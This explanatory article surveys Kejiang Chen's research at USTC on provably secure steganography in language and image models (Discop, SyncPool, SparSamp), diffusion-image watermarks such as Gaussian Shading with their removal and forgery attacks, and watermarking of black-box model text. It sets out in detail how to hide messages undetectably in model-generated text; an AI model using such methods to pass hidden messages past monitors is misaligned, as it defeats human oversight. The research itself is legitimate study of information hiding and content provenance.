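# Kejiang Chen's research on watermarking and AI security at the University of Science and Technology of China

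## Who is Kejiang Chen, and how did his work on hidden messages begin?

Kejiang Chen is an associate professor at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. He works on information hiding, which means placing a signal in a picture, recording or text so that an onlooker does not notice it. He began with secret messages and later applied the same mathematics to watermarks for AI-generated content. Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu, who supervised his doctorate, co-wrote most of his papers.

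Chen earned a bachelor's degree in communication engineering from Shanghai University in 2015 and went straight to USTC for a doctorate in cybersecurity, which he finished in 2020. He spent the second half of 2019 as a research intern at Alibaba. He was a postdoctoral researcher at USTC from July 2020 to June 2022 and then joined the faculty. USTC's faculty page lists him as an associate professor who supervises master's candidates, and Hefei University of Technology's *When AI Becomes a "Secret Agent"* (2025) also gives his title as associate professor. His own page still lists him as a research associate, but it is probably out of date, as its latest news is from December 2024.

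### Who did what

Chen's place in a paper's author list suggests what he contributed. In computer security, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work and is often a student. The corresponding author is responsible for the paper to the journal and its readers, and in a university laboratory has usually directed the project. On Chen's early papers, he is often the first author and Zhang is the corresponding author. From about 2021, Chen is mostly the corresponding author and someone else is first. The 2023 paper on Discop, a method for hiding messages that takes up much of this section, lists Jinyang Ding as first author and both Chen and Zhang as corresponding authors, so Chen deserves part of the credit for the method but not all of it.

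Ding designed Discop as a master's student at USTC and names Zhang, not Chen, as his adviser. Yaofei Wang, who co-authored Discop and many earlier steganography papers, is now an associate professor at Hefei University of Technology.

Chen's publication list shows what the others worked on but not what posts they held. Kai Zeng worked on hidden messages that survive lossy channels. Zijin Yang moved from provably secure image steganography to Gaussian Shading, the group's best-known image watermark. Yuang Qi solved a decoding problem described below and, with Xiao Yu, worked on recognising machine-written text. Jiawei Zhao led a project on protecting text from misuse by language models. All five appear as first authors with Chen as corresponding author, which is usual for students but doesn't prove that they were students.

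Xi Yang led the work on watermarking text. Jie Zhang appears repeatedly on papers about protecting models and tracing text, and Han Fang on those about robust image watermarks. Zhang and Fang have both been corresponding authors, so they seem more like colleagues.

### Hidden messages and watermarks

Encryption hides the content of a message, while steganography hides its existence. In the standard illustration, Alice and Bob are prisoners who want to plan an escape, but the warden, Eve, reads everything they send and will cut them off if anything looks odd. An encrypted note would look odd, but a holiday photograph with the plan hidden in its pixels may not. By convention, Eve knows everything about the method except the secret key that Alice and Bob share.

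A watermark is also a hidden signal, but it carries information about the content it is embedded in, such as who made a picture or which model wrote a paragraph. The owner may openly announce that the watermark exists. An opponent tries to remove it or forge it onto other content, so it has to survive compression, cropping or rewording. In steganography, the carrier is disposable, and the opponent wins just by detecting that it hides a message. The two fields share many techniques but have different priorities. Most of what is distinctive in Chen's later work comes from also requiring watermarks to meet steganography's standard of invisibility.

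### From altering pictures to sampling from a model

Kejiang Chen's first paper appeared in 2016, according to his page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. A version for JPEG images followed, which Chen dates to 2018 on his own page and dblp lists under 2019, the year of the journal issue. Both papers concern adaptive steganography, in which the sender hides a message in an existing picture. Each pixel (or JPEG coefficient) is given a cost, an estimate of how much a small change there would help a detector. Changes in grass or gravel have lower costs than changes in clear sky. A coding algorithm then finds the set of changes that encodes the message at the lowest total cost. Chen's two papers were about how to define the costs.

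These methods are limited because nobody knows the true probability distribution of photographs. A cost is a guess about what detectors will measure, and the next detector may measure something else. Trained detectors do detect the use of these methods.

Provable security replaces that race with a game. A tester, which may be any program that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time, receives samples from either the ordinary source of content or the hiding scheme, which uses a key the tester doesn't have. The tester may choose the messages to hide and examine as many samples as it has time for, and then it must guess which source they came from. Let P₁ be the chance that it guesses "hidden message" when the samples come from the scheme, and P₀ the chance that it guesses the same when they come from the ordinary source. The scheme is secure if |P₁ − P₀| is negligible for every such tester, meaning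 that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer.

In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford gave a definition of this kind in terms of computational indistinguishability. They also showed that any secure scheme must be able to sample from the ordinary source, and built one that draws documents from that source until a keyed function of one equals the bits to send. Hiding e bits in a document this way takes about 2ᵉ draws. No sampler existed for photographs or human prose, so for years the theory had little practical use.

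Generative models supplied the sampler. In 2018 Chen co-authored a paper, with Kuan Yang as first author, that hid messages in images from a model that predicts one pixel at a time. *Discop*, by Ding, Chen and colleagues, calls it the first use of a deep generative model in provably secure steganography, though the group is describing its own work. *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account the same year and described two ways to combine them.

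The first route works with models that turn a latent, an array of random numbers, into an image. The sender encrypts the message so that its bits look random. The program divides the bell curve that the latent's numbers follow into 2ᵖ slices of equal probability, uses each group of p bits to choose a slice, and draws a random value from it. Since every slice is equally likely, the numbers still follow the bell curve and the distribution of images doesn't change. Gaussian Shading later reused this slicing for watermarks. Recovering the bits is harder. With a variational autoencoder, the receiver needs a separately trained network, and accuracy fell from 97.3% at one bit per latent number to 66.9% at four. With Glow, a model that can be run exactly in reverse, accuracy stayed at about 99%.

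Two neural detectors did barely better than guessing on these images, with error rates of 49% or slightly higher. To check that the detectors worked, Chen and colleagues also tested them on images hiding messages with twice as many ones as zeros, and the error rates dropped to 15% and 10%. The images were cartoon faces at most 64 pixels across, so the experiment does little more than demonstrate the principle.

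The second route suits models that assign a probability to each possible next element, such as WaveNet, which generates speech one sample at a time. A good compressor turns a predictable recording into a short string of random-looking bits. Running it in reverse turns random-looking bits, such as an encrypted message, into a plausible recording. The paper gives a three-bit example. The message 010, read as a binary fraction, is 0.25. The model's first three options, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, divide the line from 0 to 1, and 0.25 falls in the first interval, from 0 to 0.4. Each later step divides the chosen interval again, until the remaining interval runs from 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.25 is the only three-bit fraction in it.

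The method's flaw is that it changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. In the same example, the model gives this output a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, but a random three-bit message produces it with probability 0.125. Chen and colleagues proved that the divergence between the two distributions stays below 2/n for n samples, so it approaches zero as recordings get longer. Five years later, Ding and colleagues, including Chen, judged this insufficient because the cryptographic definition requires the gap to shrink with the length of the key, not the length of the message. They added that rounding in the published code of such methods distorts the probabilities further.

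The proofs in all of this work compare hidden-message output with the same model's normal output, never with human writing or real photographs, so "ordinary" means ordinary for the model. If Eve suspects all machine-made text, no proof of this kind protects Alice. The usual answer is that generated content is now so common that sharing it attracts no attention. That seems fair, but it is a claim about society, which the proofs don't cover.

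### Discop

Discop removes the distortion altogether. For each token (a word or a piece of one) it writes, a language model assigns a probability to every possible option, then uses a random number to pick one. Discop keeps those probabilities and changes only how the random number is used to pick the token.

Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6. In copy 0, a covers the interval from 0 to 0.4 and b covers 0.4 to 1. Copy 1 shifts these intervals left by 0.5 and wraps whatever falls below 0 around to the other end, so a covers 0.5 to 0.9, and b covers 0 to 0.5 and 0.9 to 1. Each token has the same total length in both copies, so both represent the same distribution.

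Alice and Bob share a key that seeds the same stream of pseudo-random numbers. If the next number is 0.3, it lands on a in copy 0 and on b in copy 1. Alice uses the copy that matches the bit she wants to send, so she writes a for 0 and b for 1. Bob has the same 0.3 and gets the same probabilities by running the same model on the same preceding text, so he can work out the bit from the token he receives. If the next number is instead 0.45, it lands on b in both copies, so Alice writes b without sending a bit. Bob can work out that no bit was sent, so they stay synchronized.

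This failure occurs for numbers from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.9 to 1, which is a fifth of the line, so a pair like this carries 0.8 bits on average. The theoretical maximum is the entropy, which measures the average unpredictability of the choice and is 0.97 bits here.

If a number is uniformly random between 0 and 1, then so is that number shifted by 0.5. Token a therefore comes up 40% of the time whichever copy the message selects. The divergence at each step is exactly zero, so a tester can attack only the pseudo-random generator.

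The basic method wastes a lot of capacity with a real vocabulary. Sending more bits per token requires more copies, which overlap more, and the probability of the most likely token limits how many bits can be sent. Ding and colleagues therefore arrange the vocabulary as a Huffman tree, a structure from data compression that turns one choice among thousands of tokens into a series of two-way choices, each as evenly balanced as possible. Each two-way choice may then carry a bit. In their example, the model continues "Hello, my" and reaches the word "god" through three choices, the first and third of which carry a bit.

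They tested this by having GPT-2, a 2019 language model, continue 100 film reviews by 100 tokens each. Discop hid between 3.48 and 5.76 bits per token, or 92 to 95% of the entropy, depending on how many unlikely tokens the settings allowed. Without the tree, it hid only 1.84 to 2.29 bits per token. Hiding one bit took between 0.002 and 0.006 seconds. Generation took 14 to 21% longer than normal under most settings, and about twice as long when any token in the vocabulary was allowed, because the program rebuilds the tree at every token.

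Discop requires both parties to have the model's actual probabilities, which commercial chatbots generally do not provide in full, and to agree on a secret key beforehand. These two requirements shaped what the group did next.

### When the text splits two ways

The early tests of Discop also did not account for a practical problem. Alice's model produces tokens, but she sends text, which Bob has to split back into tokens. If her model produced "any" and then "thing", Bob's software may well treat the result as the single token "anything". He then decodes the wrong bits. His model also continues from a different token history than hers, so every later probability is wrong too, and ordinary error-correcting codes cannot fix the resulting errors.

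Earlier fixes deleted the troublesome tokens from the list of candidates, which changes the distribution and invalidates the security proof. In *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced SyncPool, which keeps every token's original probability. Before each choice, the program groups tokens into pools when one is the beginning of another, as with "any" and "anything". It then uses the message to choose a pool. If the pool holds several tokens, the program picks one using a second shared random number that is unrelated to the message. Bob needs only to recognise the pool, because he can use the shared number to work out which token Alice used.

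Without the fix, 1.8 to 2.8% of message bits were wrong in English (with the model Llama 2) and 1.7 to 6.3% in Chinese (with Baichuan2). With it, none were, but the text could carry less of the message. In English, capacity fell from 1.30 to 1.00 bits per token when the model chose among its 16 most likely tokens, and from 1.81 to 0.39 when it chose among 256. The loss was larger with 256 because a longer list is more likely to contain a very short token, and all the tokens that begin with it go into one pool. In Chinese, capacity with 256 tokens fell less, from 3.99 to 3.05. Qi and colleagues conclude that there is "no significant decrease in utilization efficiency", which is hard to reconcile with the drop in English from 88% of the entropy to 18%. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the loss a considerable limitation.

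Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), an outside group, addressed that loss in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*. They point out that SyncPool uses all the randomness inside a pool to keep the two sides synchronized, and none to carry the message. Their replacement keeps the security guarantee and comes close to the theoretical maximum capacity in both English and Chinese. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, which covers 148 methods, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) compare six fixes and credit only SyncPool with both error-free decoding and an unchanged distribution. They still list achieving both with little computation as an open problem.

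### How Discop compares now

The first scheme to overtake Discop, *SparSamp* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025), came partly from the same people. Wang led the work from Hefei, with Chen and Ding as co-authors. SparSamp takes a block of message bits, for example 64, and adds it as a fraction to the shared random number. Each possible block would give a slightly different number, so the resulting token rules out every block whose number would have selected a different token. The remaining blocks are spaced further apart for the next token, and the process repeats until only one is left. SparSamp doesn't need to build a tree. On GPT-2 with the full vocabulary, it hid 5.98 bits per token, compared with Discop's 5.63, and 755 bits per second, compared with 19.8.

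Hardware or code accounts for part of the speed gap, since the timing in the Discop paper works out at about 159 bits per second for the same setting, eight times what Wang and colleagues measured. With unlikely tokens cut off, as is common in practice, the gap nearly closes, at 462 bits per second against 422.

Pang and Bai (2026) provide an outside comparison in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, where they ran seven earlier schemes and their own on three newer language models. Their scheme keeps a list of up to about a million candidate messages, removes those that each new token contradicts, and extends the rest by one bit whenever the list gets short. A 20-bit check at the end picks out the true message. The table gives the share of the text's information content that carried the message. FDPSS and Shimmer are both from 2025, and Pang and Bai also co-wrote Shimmer.

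| Scheme | Mistral | Qwen2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discop (with tree) | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| FDPSS (group variant) | 59% | 62% | 58% |
| Shimmer | 78% | 84% | 72% |
| SparSamp | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| List decoding | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The winning scheme is the testers' own, which is normal in this field but worth remembering. Pang and Bai rank Shimmer above Discop in their discussion, but Discop does slightly better in these results on all three models. Discop therefore still competes fairly well with its 2025 rivals, though it clearly loses to SparSamp and list decoding.

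The amount of data that can be hidden now depends more on the model than on the scheme. Modern chat models are far more predictable than GPT-2. In the same tests, ordinary output from Llama 3 had an entropy of about 0.6 bits per token, and Discop hid 0.51 bits per token in it, a tenth of what it hid in GPT-2's output. At that entropy, even a perfect scheme could hide only about 60 bits, or eight characters of plain text, in a 100-token reply.

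## How can an AI-generated image be marked without changing what the model produces?

An image model has far more randomness to hide a signal in than a chat model does. Stable Diffusion, the open image model that Chen's group mostly tests on, starts each picture from 16,384 random numbers, called a latent. The group hides an identifier in those numbers so that a company can later tell whether its model made a picture and which user asked for it. Governments increasingly want this. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal mandate in China and a requirement for machine-readable marks in the European Union.

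### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. It starts from a latent, an array of four 64 × 64 channels of numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A neural network treats this array as a noisy picture and gradually removes the noise, guided by the user's prompt, usually over about 50 steps. A decoder then turns the result into a 512 × 512 pixel picture.

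Some versions of this procedure add no new randomness, so the latent and the prompt determine the picture. The owner can then estimate the latent from the finished picture by running the steps backwards, which is called inversion. The estimate is rough but good enough, even without the prompt.

In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) sort earlier watermarks by where they enter this process. Post-processing methods alter the pixels of the finished picture, which reduces its quality somewhat. Stable Signature retrains the decoder so that everything it produces carries a signature, but the retraining takes computing time and changes the model. Tree-Ring needs no training. It writes a circular pattern into the frequencies of the latent and checks for it after inversion. With the pattern added, the latent no longer follows the bell curve, and the model's pictures become less varied.

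### How Gaussian Shading works

Gaussian Shading also writes to the latent, but without changing its distribution. The owner gives each user a 256-bit watermark, and the program repeats it 64 times to fill the latent's 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 positions. The copies would make an obvious pattern, so the program encrypts them with ChaCha20, a standard stream cipher. ChaCha20 stretches a secret key into a keystream of random-looking bits and flips a watermark bit wherever the keystream has a 1, so the encrypted bits look like fair coin tosses.

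These bits then choose the latent's numbers, using the equal slices of the bell curve from the group's 2018 steganography. If *l* bits pick slice *i* of 2ˡ, counting from 0, and *u* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, the latent value is

z = ppf((u + i) / 2ˡ)

where ppf converts a probability into the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The group uses l = 1, so there are only two slices and each bit decides whether a number is negative or positive. For example, if i = 1 and u = 0.3, then (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65 and z = ppf(0.65) = 0.385. The model turns the finished latent into a picture in the normal way.

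To read the watermark, the owner inverts the picture and computes

i = ⌊2ˡ · cdf(z)⌋

for each number, where cdf is the reverse of ppf and the brackets mean rounding down. For 0.385 this gives 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, which rounds down to 1, the original bit. Inversion might return 0.2 or 0.6 instead of 0.385 without doing any harm, but an estimate just below zero would give the wrong bit. The copies deal with such errors: the program decrypts all 16,384 bits and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each watermark bit. It then looks for the user whose watermark matches best. A picture without a watermark matches about half the bits by chance, so the owner can set the required number of matches high enough to make false alarms as rare as one in a million.

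A longer watermark leaves fewer copies for the vote. With 1,024 bits and 16 copies, the program correctly read 88% of the bits from distorted pictures, down from 97% with a shorter watermark.

### What the proof says

Yang and colleagues call the method performance-lossless, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish marked images from unmarked ones. They prove this by contradiction, adapting the security game from steganography.

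An efficient test that could tell watermarked pictures from ordinary ones would also give an efficient attack on the ChaCha20 cipher, and nobody knows of such an attack. The sampling formula produces an ordinary latent from truly random bits and a watermarked latent from encrypted bits. Anyone could therefore run bits of unknown origin through the formula and the image model, which both take reasonable time, and test the resulting picture to learn whether the bits were random or came from ChaCha20.

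The argument holds only if the key stays secret and the cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe. It doesn't cover whether the watermark survives editing, and it applies to only one picture per key, a limit that turned out to be very important.

### Why each picture needs a fresh key

If the owner reuses the key for the same user, the cipher produces the same encrypted bits every time. Each bit sets the sign of one number in the latent, so all 16,384 signs are identical in every picture that user makes, and only the sizes of the numbers vary. Two unrelated latents agree in sign at about half their positions, so anyone who inverts two of these pictures can tell that their latents are related.

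Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Ruhr University Bochum pointed this out in *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*. They also wrote a proof that covers many images, provided the owner never repeats a nonce, a number that goes into the cipher with the key and changes the keystream just as a new key would.

They used two scores to measure the damage from reusing the same key and nonce. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. It was 66.7 both without a watermark and with a new nonce each time, but 69.0 with reuse. The average visual difference between pictures measures variety. It was 0.630 without a watermark, 0.627 with new nonces and 0.547 with reuse.

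The published code for Gaussian Shading creates a new key and nonce for every picture, so it meets the condition. But this would be very awkward for a large image service, because the owner has to store every key and nonce and try each pair on every picture that needs checking. Each try is another chance of a false match, so the threshold also has to rise as the number of stored pairs grows.

### The first experiments

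Yang and colleagues compared Gaussian Shading with five other watermarks on three versions of Stable Diffusion. They distorted the pictures in nine ways, including heavy JPEG compression, cropping, blurring, added noise and a sixfold change in brightness. These are the results for version 2.1, with the threshold set for one false alarm in a million. The detection and bit figures are averages over the nine distortions.

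| Method | Watermark | Pictures detected | Bits read correctly | FID (unmarked: 25.23) | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd (post-processing) | 256 bits | 60% | 69% | 24.45 | 8.25 |
| RivaGAN (post-processing) | 32 bits | 71% | 90% | 24.24 | 12.29 |
| Stable Signature | 48 bits | 50% | 75% | 25.45 | 2.48 |
| Tree-Ring | yes or no | 91% | n/a | 25.43 | 2.58 |
| Gaussian Shading | 256 bits | 99.6% | 97% | 25.20 | 0.36 |

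The t-value compares the change in FID with the ordinary variation between batches, and a value above 2.10 counts as a real change. Only Gaussian Shading stayed below 2.10. The test detects improvement as well as damage, and the two post-processing methods in the table had better FID scores than unmarked pictures.

In a tracing test, 1,000 users made ten pictures each, and the program had to identify which of a million registered users had made each picture. It was almost always right for seven of the nine distortions, and right 95.5% of the time after the brightness change.

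The paper lists several limits. Inversion works only with certain sampling procedures, keys need careful management, and outsiders cannot check a watermark without the owner's help. The method is also vulnerable to forgery, in which someone makes a picture that traces back to an innocent user.

### Gaussian Shading++

The follow-up, *Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removes the need for a store of keys by putting the changing part of the key inside the picture. Two of the latent's four channels become a header that carries a random 32-bit seed, new for each picture. The seed and a permanent secret key produce the keystream for the other two channels, which hold 32 copies of the 256-bit watermark. To check a picture, the owner decodes the header, rebuilds the keystream and uses it to read the watermark.

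The header has to survive errors and still look random, and these aims conflict. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy, which is a pattern that a tester can find. Pseudorandom error-correcting codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024, hide the pattern from anyone without the key. The encoder computes

c = G · seed ⊕ e

where G is a secret matrix, e is random noise that flips some of the bits, and ⊕ adds bits without carrying. Before the noise, the string passes a long list of secret checks, each of which requires a few particular positions to contain an even number of ones. The owner knows the positions, finds that the checks still pass more often than chance, and uses them to correct errors. Anyone else would have to solve a form of "learning parity with noise", a problem about error-ridden equations that cryptographers believe is hard.

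With this header, the proof covers many pictures under one permanent key. The proof allows a longer seed as the required security rises, but the experiments fix the seed at 32 bits. At that length, after about 77,000 pictures, two will probably share a seed and therefore a keystream. That is not many pictures for a commercial service, so a longer seed would be better for real deployment.

The second change is how the program counts votes. Gaussian Shading gives every copy of a bit an equal vote, even though a latent value close to zero is much more likely to have switched sign. Gaussian Shading++ uses soft-decision decoding, which weights each vote by its reliability. Under its formula, a recovered value of 0.1 counts for about 0.04 of a vote and a value of 2 for about 0.70. This helped most with blurred pictures, where accuracy rose from 94.8% to 97.2%. It made little difference for most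 other distortions.

Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song had already built a watermark that uses a pseudorandom code for the whole latent. Yang and colleagues found that it weakened when users changed the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. The owner doesn't know which value a user chose, so Yang and colleagues inverted every picture with a value of 3. The table shows the share of pictures in which each method's watermark was detected.

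| Guidance scale | JPEG: Gunn, Zhao and Song | JPEG: Gaussian Shading++ | Blur: Gunn, Zhao and Song | Blur: Gaussian Shading++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| 9 | 89.8% | 96.6% | 78.4% | 93.8% |
| 15 | 74.6% | 83.8% | 43.4% | 78.2% |

Without distortion, both methods found at least 99% of watermarks at every setting. Gaussian Shading++ handles the mismatch better, but it is less robust than the original with a fixed key. With added noise, for example, it found 91.8% of watermarks, while the original found all of them. If the header fails, the program cannot decrypt the watermark, even if the watermark itself survived. The header fails particularly often when a neural network compresses and rebuilds the picture.

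Yang and colleagues also argue that their proof is stronger than the one for the rival watermark, because the rival encodes some fixed bits along with the random ones. I would not put it so strongly, because the rival passed all their statistical tests, though two only narrowly, and Thietke and colleagues accept that it meets the same security definition.

The third change lets outsiders check a watermark. The owner signs the user's number with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The 256 bits consist of a 32-bit number and a 224-bit signature. A signature fails if even one bit is wrong, so the watermark becomes much less robust. Correct tracing fell from 97.6% to 15.8% for blurred pictures and from 97.2% to 72.2% for JPEG-compressed ones. The watermark's presence is also no longer secret, since anyone can run the detector.

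In return, the signature offers some protection against forgery. The forgery success rate fell from 89% to 36% when the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the owner used 2.1, but only from 94% to 84% when both used 2.1. A sufficiently accurate forgery still passes because the signature covers the user's number, not the picture's content.

### T2SMark: robustness and variety

The group designed its next method, *T2SMark* (2025), to recover the robustness lost by using the random header. Jindong Yang, Han Fang, Weiming Zhang, Nenghai Yu and Chen wrote the paper, with Fang and Chen as corresponding authors. A different Yang, Zijin Yang, led the two earlier papers.

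T2SMark avoids unreliable numbers by storing bits only in values above 0.674 or below −0.674, which make up half of the bell curve. It fills the other positions with random values from the middle. A secret key decides which positions carry bits. The first channel holds a random 16-bit session key, and the other three hold the 256-bit watermark, encrypted with that session key. Each watermark bit gets only 24 numbers, but their signs rarely flip. Restricting the bits to large values raised accuracy on distorted pictures from 93.1% to 97.5%.

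On Stable Diffusion 2.1, T2SMark detected 99.8% of distorted pictures, the same as Gaussian Shading with a fixed key. Its variety score of 0.707 matched that of the unmarked model, while Gaussian Shading scored 0.645. The watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song kept the variety but survived distortion in only 29% of pictures, partly because the test used a faster, less accurate form of inversion. Even on undistorted pictures, only 65% of that watermark's bits were read correctly, compared with 100% in the Gaussian Shading++ experiments. The T2SMark paper does not include a test against Gaussian Shading++.

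T2SMark gives up the guarantee to achieve this. The way it stores the session key leaves faint statistical traces, as the paper acknowledges. A neural network trained to spot the watermark was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 53.2% for Gunn, Zhao and Song's method and 99.4% for fixed-key Gaussian Shading. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, T2SMark's figure fell to 51.8%. The paper describes 16 bits as enough because one user is unlikely to exhaust all 65,536 session keys, but after about 300 pictures, two of them will probably share a key.

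### How the watermarks hold up in other tests

In *CLaW*, another USTC group, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), tested Gaussian Shading on two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, its detection score was perfect for seven of eight distortions and zero for the eighth, in which they cropped the picture and enlarged what remained to full size. This is probably because enlarging moves everything in the picture, so the program looks for each bit in the wrong place. Cao and colleagues describe vulnerability to geometric changes as a weakness of watermarks added after generation, but RivaGAN, which adds its watermark after generation, scored 0.95 on the same test.

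CLaW averaged 0.992 across the eight distortions, against 0.875 for Gaussian Shading and 0.564 for Gunn, Zhao and Song's method. It adds a learned signal late in the denoising and reads it without inversion, in about a hundredth of a second instead of 1.6 seconds. However, it carries 48 bits instead of 256 and needs a trained encoder and decoder, and there is no proof that its pictures are indistinguishable from unmarked ones. Gaussian Shading also did better when software sharpened or denoised the picture.

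Deliberate removal is harder for a watermark to withstand than ordinary editing. *SHIFT* (2026) reports a removal method that makes the latent recovered from a picture look like fresh random noise. Its analysis covers schemes including Gaussian Shading and the watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song.

Forgery is arguably worse, because it can get the wrong person blamed. The original paper advised owners to protect their model, but according to *CSGuard* (2026), forgers need neither the owner's model nor any knowledge of the watermarking method. Wang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo found in *Reject and Report* (2026) that forgery also works against Gaussian Shading++. Making a watermark undetectable doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger can copy it without being able to detect it.

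Chen's group responded with SemBind, which ties the watermark to what the picture shows. In the Waterloo tests, when the forger had the owner's model, SemBind still accepted up to 55% of forgeries made by altering an existing picture and up to 46% of those made by generating a new one. The Waterloo team's own scheme, Tripwire-WM, accepted none of the altered forgeries and at most 1.8% of the newly generated ones, while accepting at least 99% of genuine pictures.

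Tripwire-WM is an addition to Gaussian Shading++ or to Gunn, Zhao and Song's watermark, and it keeps their guarantee. Those watermarks use only the signs of the numbers in the latent, so Tripwire-WM stores a coded description of the picture in the sizes of those numbers. If the description doesn't match the picture, the owner learns that someone has attempted a forgery. The owner has to generate every picture twice, first as a draft to describe and then in its final form. The protection also depends on the secrecy of the network that produces the descriptions, and no cryptographic proof supports that part of the protection.

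## How can AI-written text be marked or recognised from outside the model?

Gaussian Shading works only for someone who runs the model, and many companies that want to label AI-written text don't run one. A firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's language model sends in a prompt and gets back finished text, without the probabilities behind each word. With this black-box access, the firm can't control how the model picks words, so it has to add a watermark by editing the text afterwards. A teacher who receives an essay with no watermark can only look for any traces a model left in it. Chen's group has worked on both watermarking finished text and detecting AI-written text that has no watermark.

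### Hiding an identifier in synonyms

Xi Yang led the group's work on watermarking finished text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hid a multi-bit watermark by replacing words with synonyms, so that the owner of a leaked document could trace the copy. Their paper, *Tracing Text Provenance via Context-Aware Lexical Substitution*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022.

For each word, the program uses BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to generate 32 alternatives that suit the sentence. A second model estimates whether the sentence with the new word still follows from the original, which rules out swaps such as "love" for "hate". The two best candidates, in alphabetical order, stand for 0 and 1. If they are "needed" and "required", the program writes "needed" to store a 0 and "required" to store a 1.

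The watermark can be misread because BERT's suggestions depend on the surrounding words, and whoever reads it has only the altered text. In one failed example, the program found the pair "omitted" and "removed" and wrote "omitted", which meant 0. When it later read the altered sentence, it found the pair "excluded" and "omitted", so "omitted" now meant 1. Yang and colleagues therefore use a word only if both candidates lead back to the same pair. They also show BERT the text only up to the next word, which the program then leaves unchanged, so later changes can't affect an earlier bit.

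On three novels and on samples of Wikipedia, film reviews and news, the marked sentences scored 0.976 to 0.986 out of 1 for keeping their meaning, compared with 0.843 to 0.964 for three older methods. That comparison favours the new method, because the scoring model was also used to help choose the synonyms. On a second measure, which was not used to choose them, the new method's lead was mostly smaller, and one older method scored slightly higher on Wikipedia text. The human ratings are better evidence. Ten people gave the marked sentences an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the best older method.

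The watermark carries about one bit for every ten to twelve words, so a 32-bit user number needs 300 to 400 words. It survives scanning, photographing and retyping because these leave the words unchanged. Yang and colleagues did not test whether it survives rewording.

### A watermark that needs only a count

A small edit near a marked word can change the pair that the program finds there, which misaligns the remaining bits. In *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this weakness and dropped the identifier, so their second watermark shows only whether a text is marked. It resembles John Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method for model owners, in which the model favours words from a pseudorandom "green" list as it writes.

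The program gives each word a bit that depends on the word and the one before it:

bᵢ = RandomBinary(h(wᵢ) ⊕ h(wᵢ₋₁))

Here h is a hash function, which turns a word into a random-looking number, and ⊕ combines the two numbers bit by bit. In ordinary text, about half the words get a 1. To add the watermark, the program works from left to right, skipping names, pronouns, prepositions and other words it can't safely change. When it reaches a word with a 0, it looks for synonyms that pass two checks, one on the word's meaning and one on the sentence's, and substitutes the closest one that carries a 1. Each synonym has an even chance of carrying a 1, so if a word has three acceptable synonyms, the chance that at least one carries a 1 is 7 in 8.

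Because the formula contains no secret key, anyone who knows the hash function could compute the bits and then remove or forge the watermark. A company would have to add a key before relying on the watermark.

To detect the watermark, the program counts the 1s and computes

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / N)

where N is the number of eligible words and p̂ is the share of them that carry a 1. Suppose a text has 200 eligible words and 130 of them carry a 1. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. The same proportion in a shorter text is much weaker evidence: 65 out of 100 gives a z of 3.0, and 13 out of 20 gives 1.34, which falls short even of the 1.645 needed for a 5% false-alarm rate.

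The fast version of the test counts every eligible word. A more precise version looks up synonyms again and counts only the words that the program could have replaced. For one marked passage, the probability of such a result by chance was 3.4% under the fast test and 0.004% under the precise one. The precise test took 7.6 seconds for 200 English words, while the fast test took about 0.01 seconds.

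Yang and colleagues tested the method on 800 English and 800 Chinese answers from ChatGPT, each about 200 words or characters long. Looser limits on synonyms made the watermark easier to detect but changed more of the wording. They write that the method preserves meaning without introducing grammatical errors, but in their flocking example the program replaced "thought" with "believe", producing "is believe to have evolved". The checks on meaning matter, because when they switched off the sentence check, "warm" became "cool" and "green grass" became "purple soil".

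They also retested their earlier watermark, using a message of all 1s so that the same count would work. After they deleted a tenth of the words at random, the earlier watermark's z was 2.19, and after they deleted a fifth it was 1.42. The new watermark's z was 3.63 and 2.96 with the precise test.

### What rewording does

Yang and colleagues then tried harder attacks and measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the test misses marked texts or flags unmarked ones. When they translated half of each text into another language and back, F1 stayed above 0.75. Polishing the text with GPT-3.5 lowered F1 more. Giving every replaceable word a 50% chance of being replaced by a synonym nearly erased the watermark, because each new word changes its own bit and the next word's.

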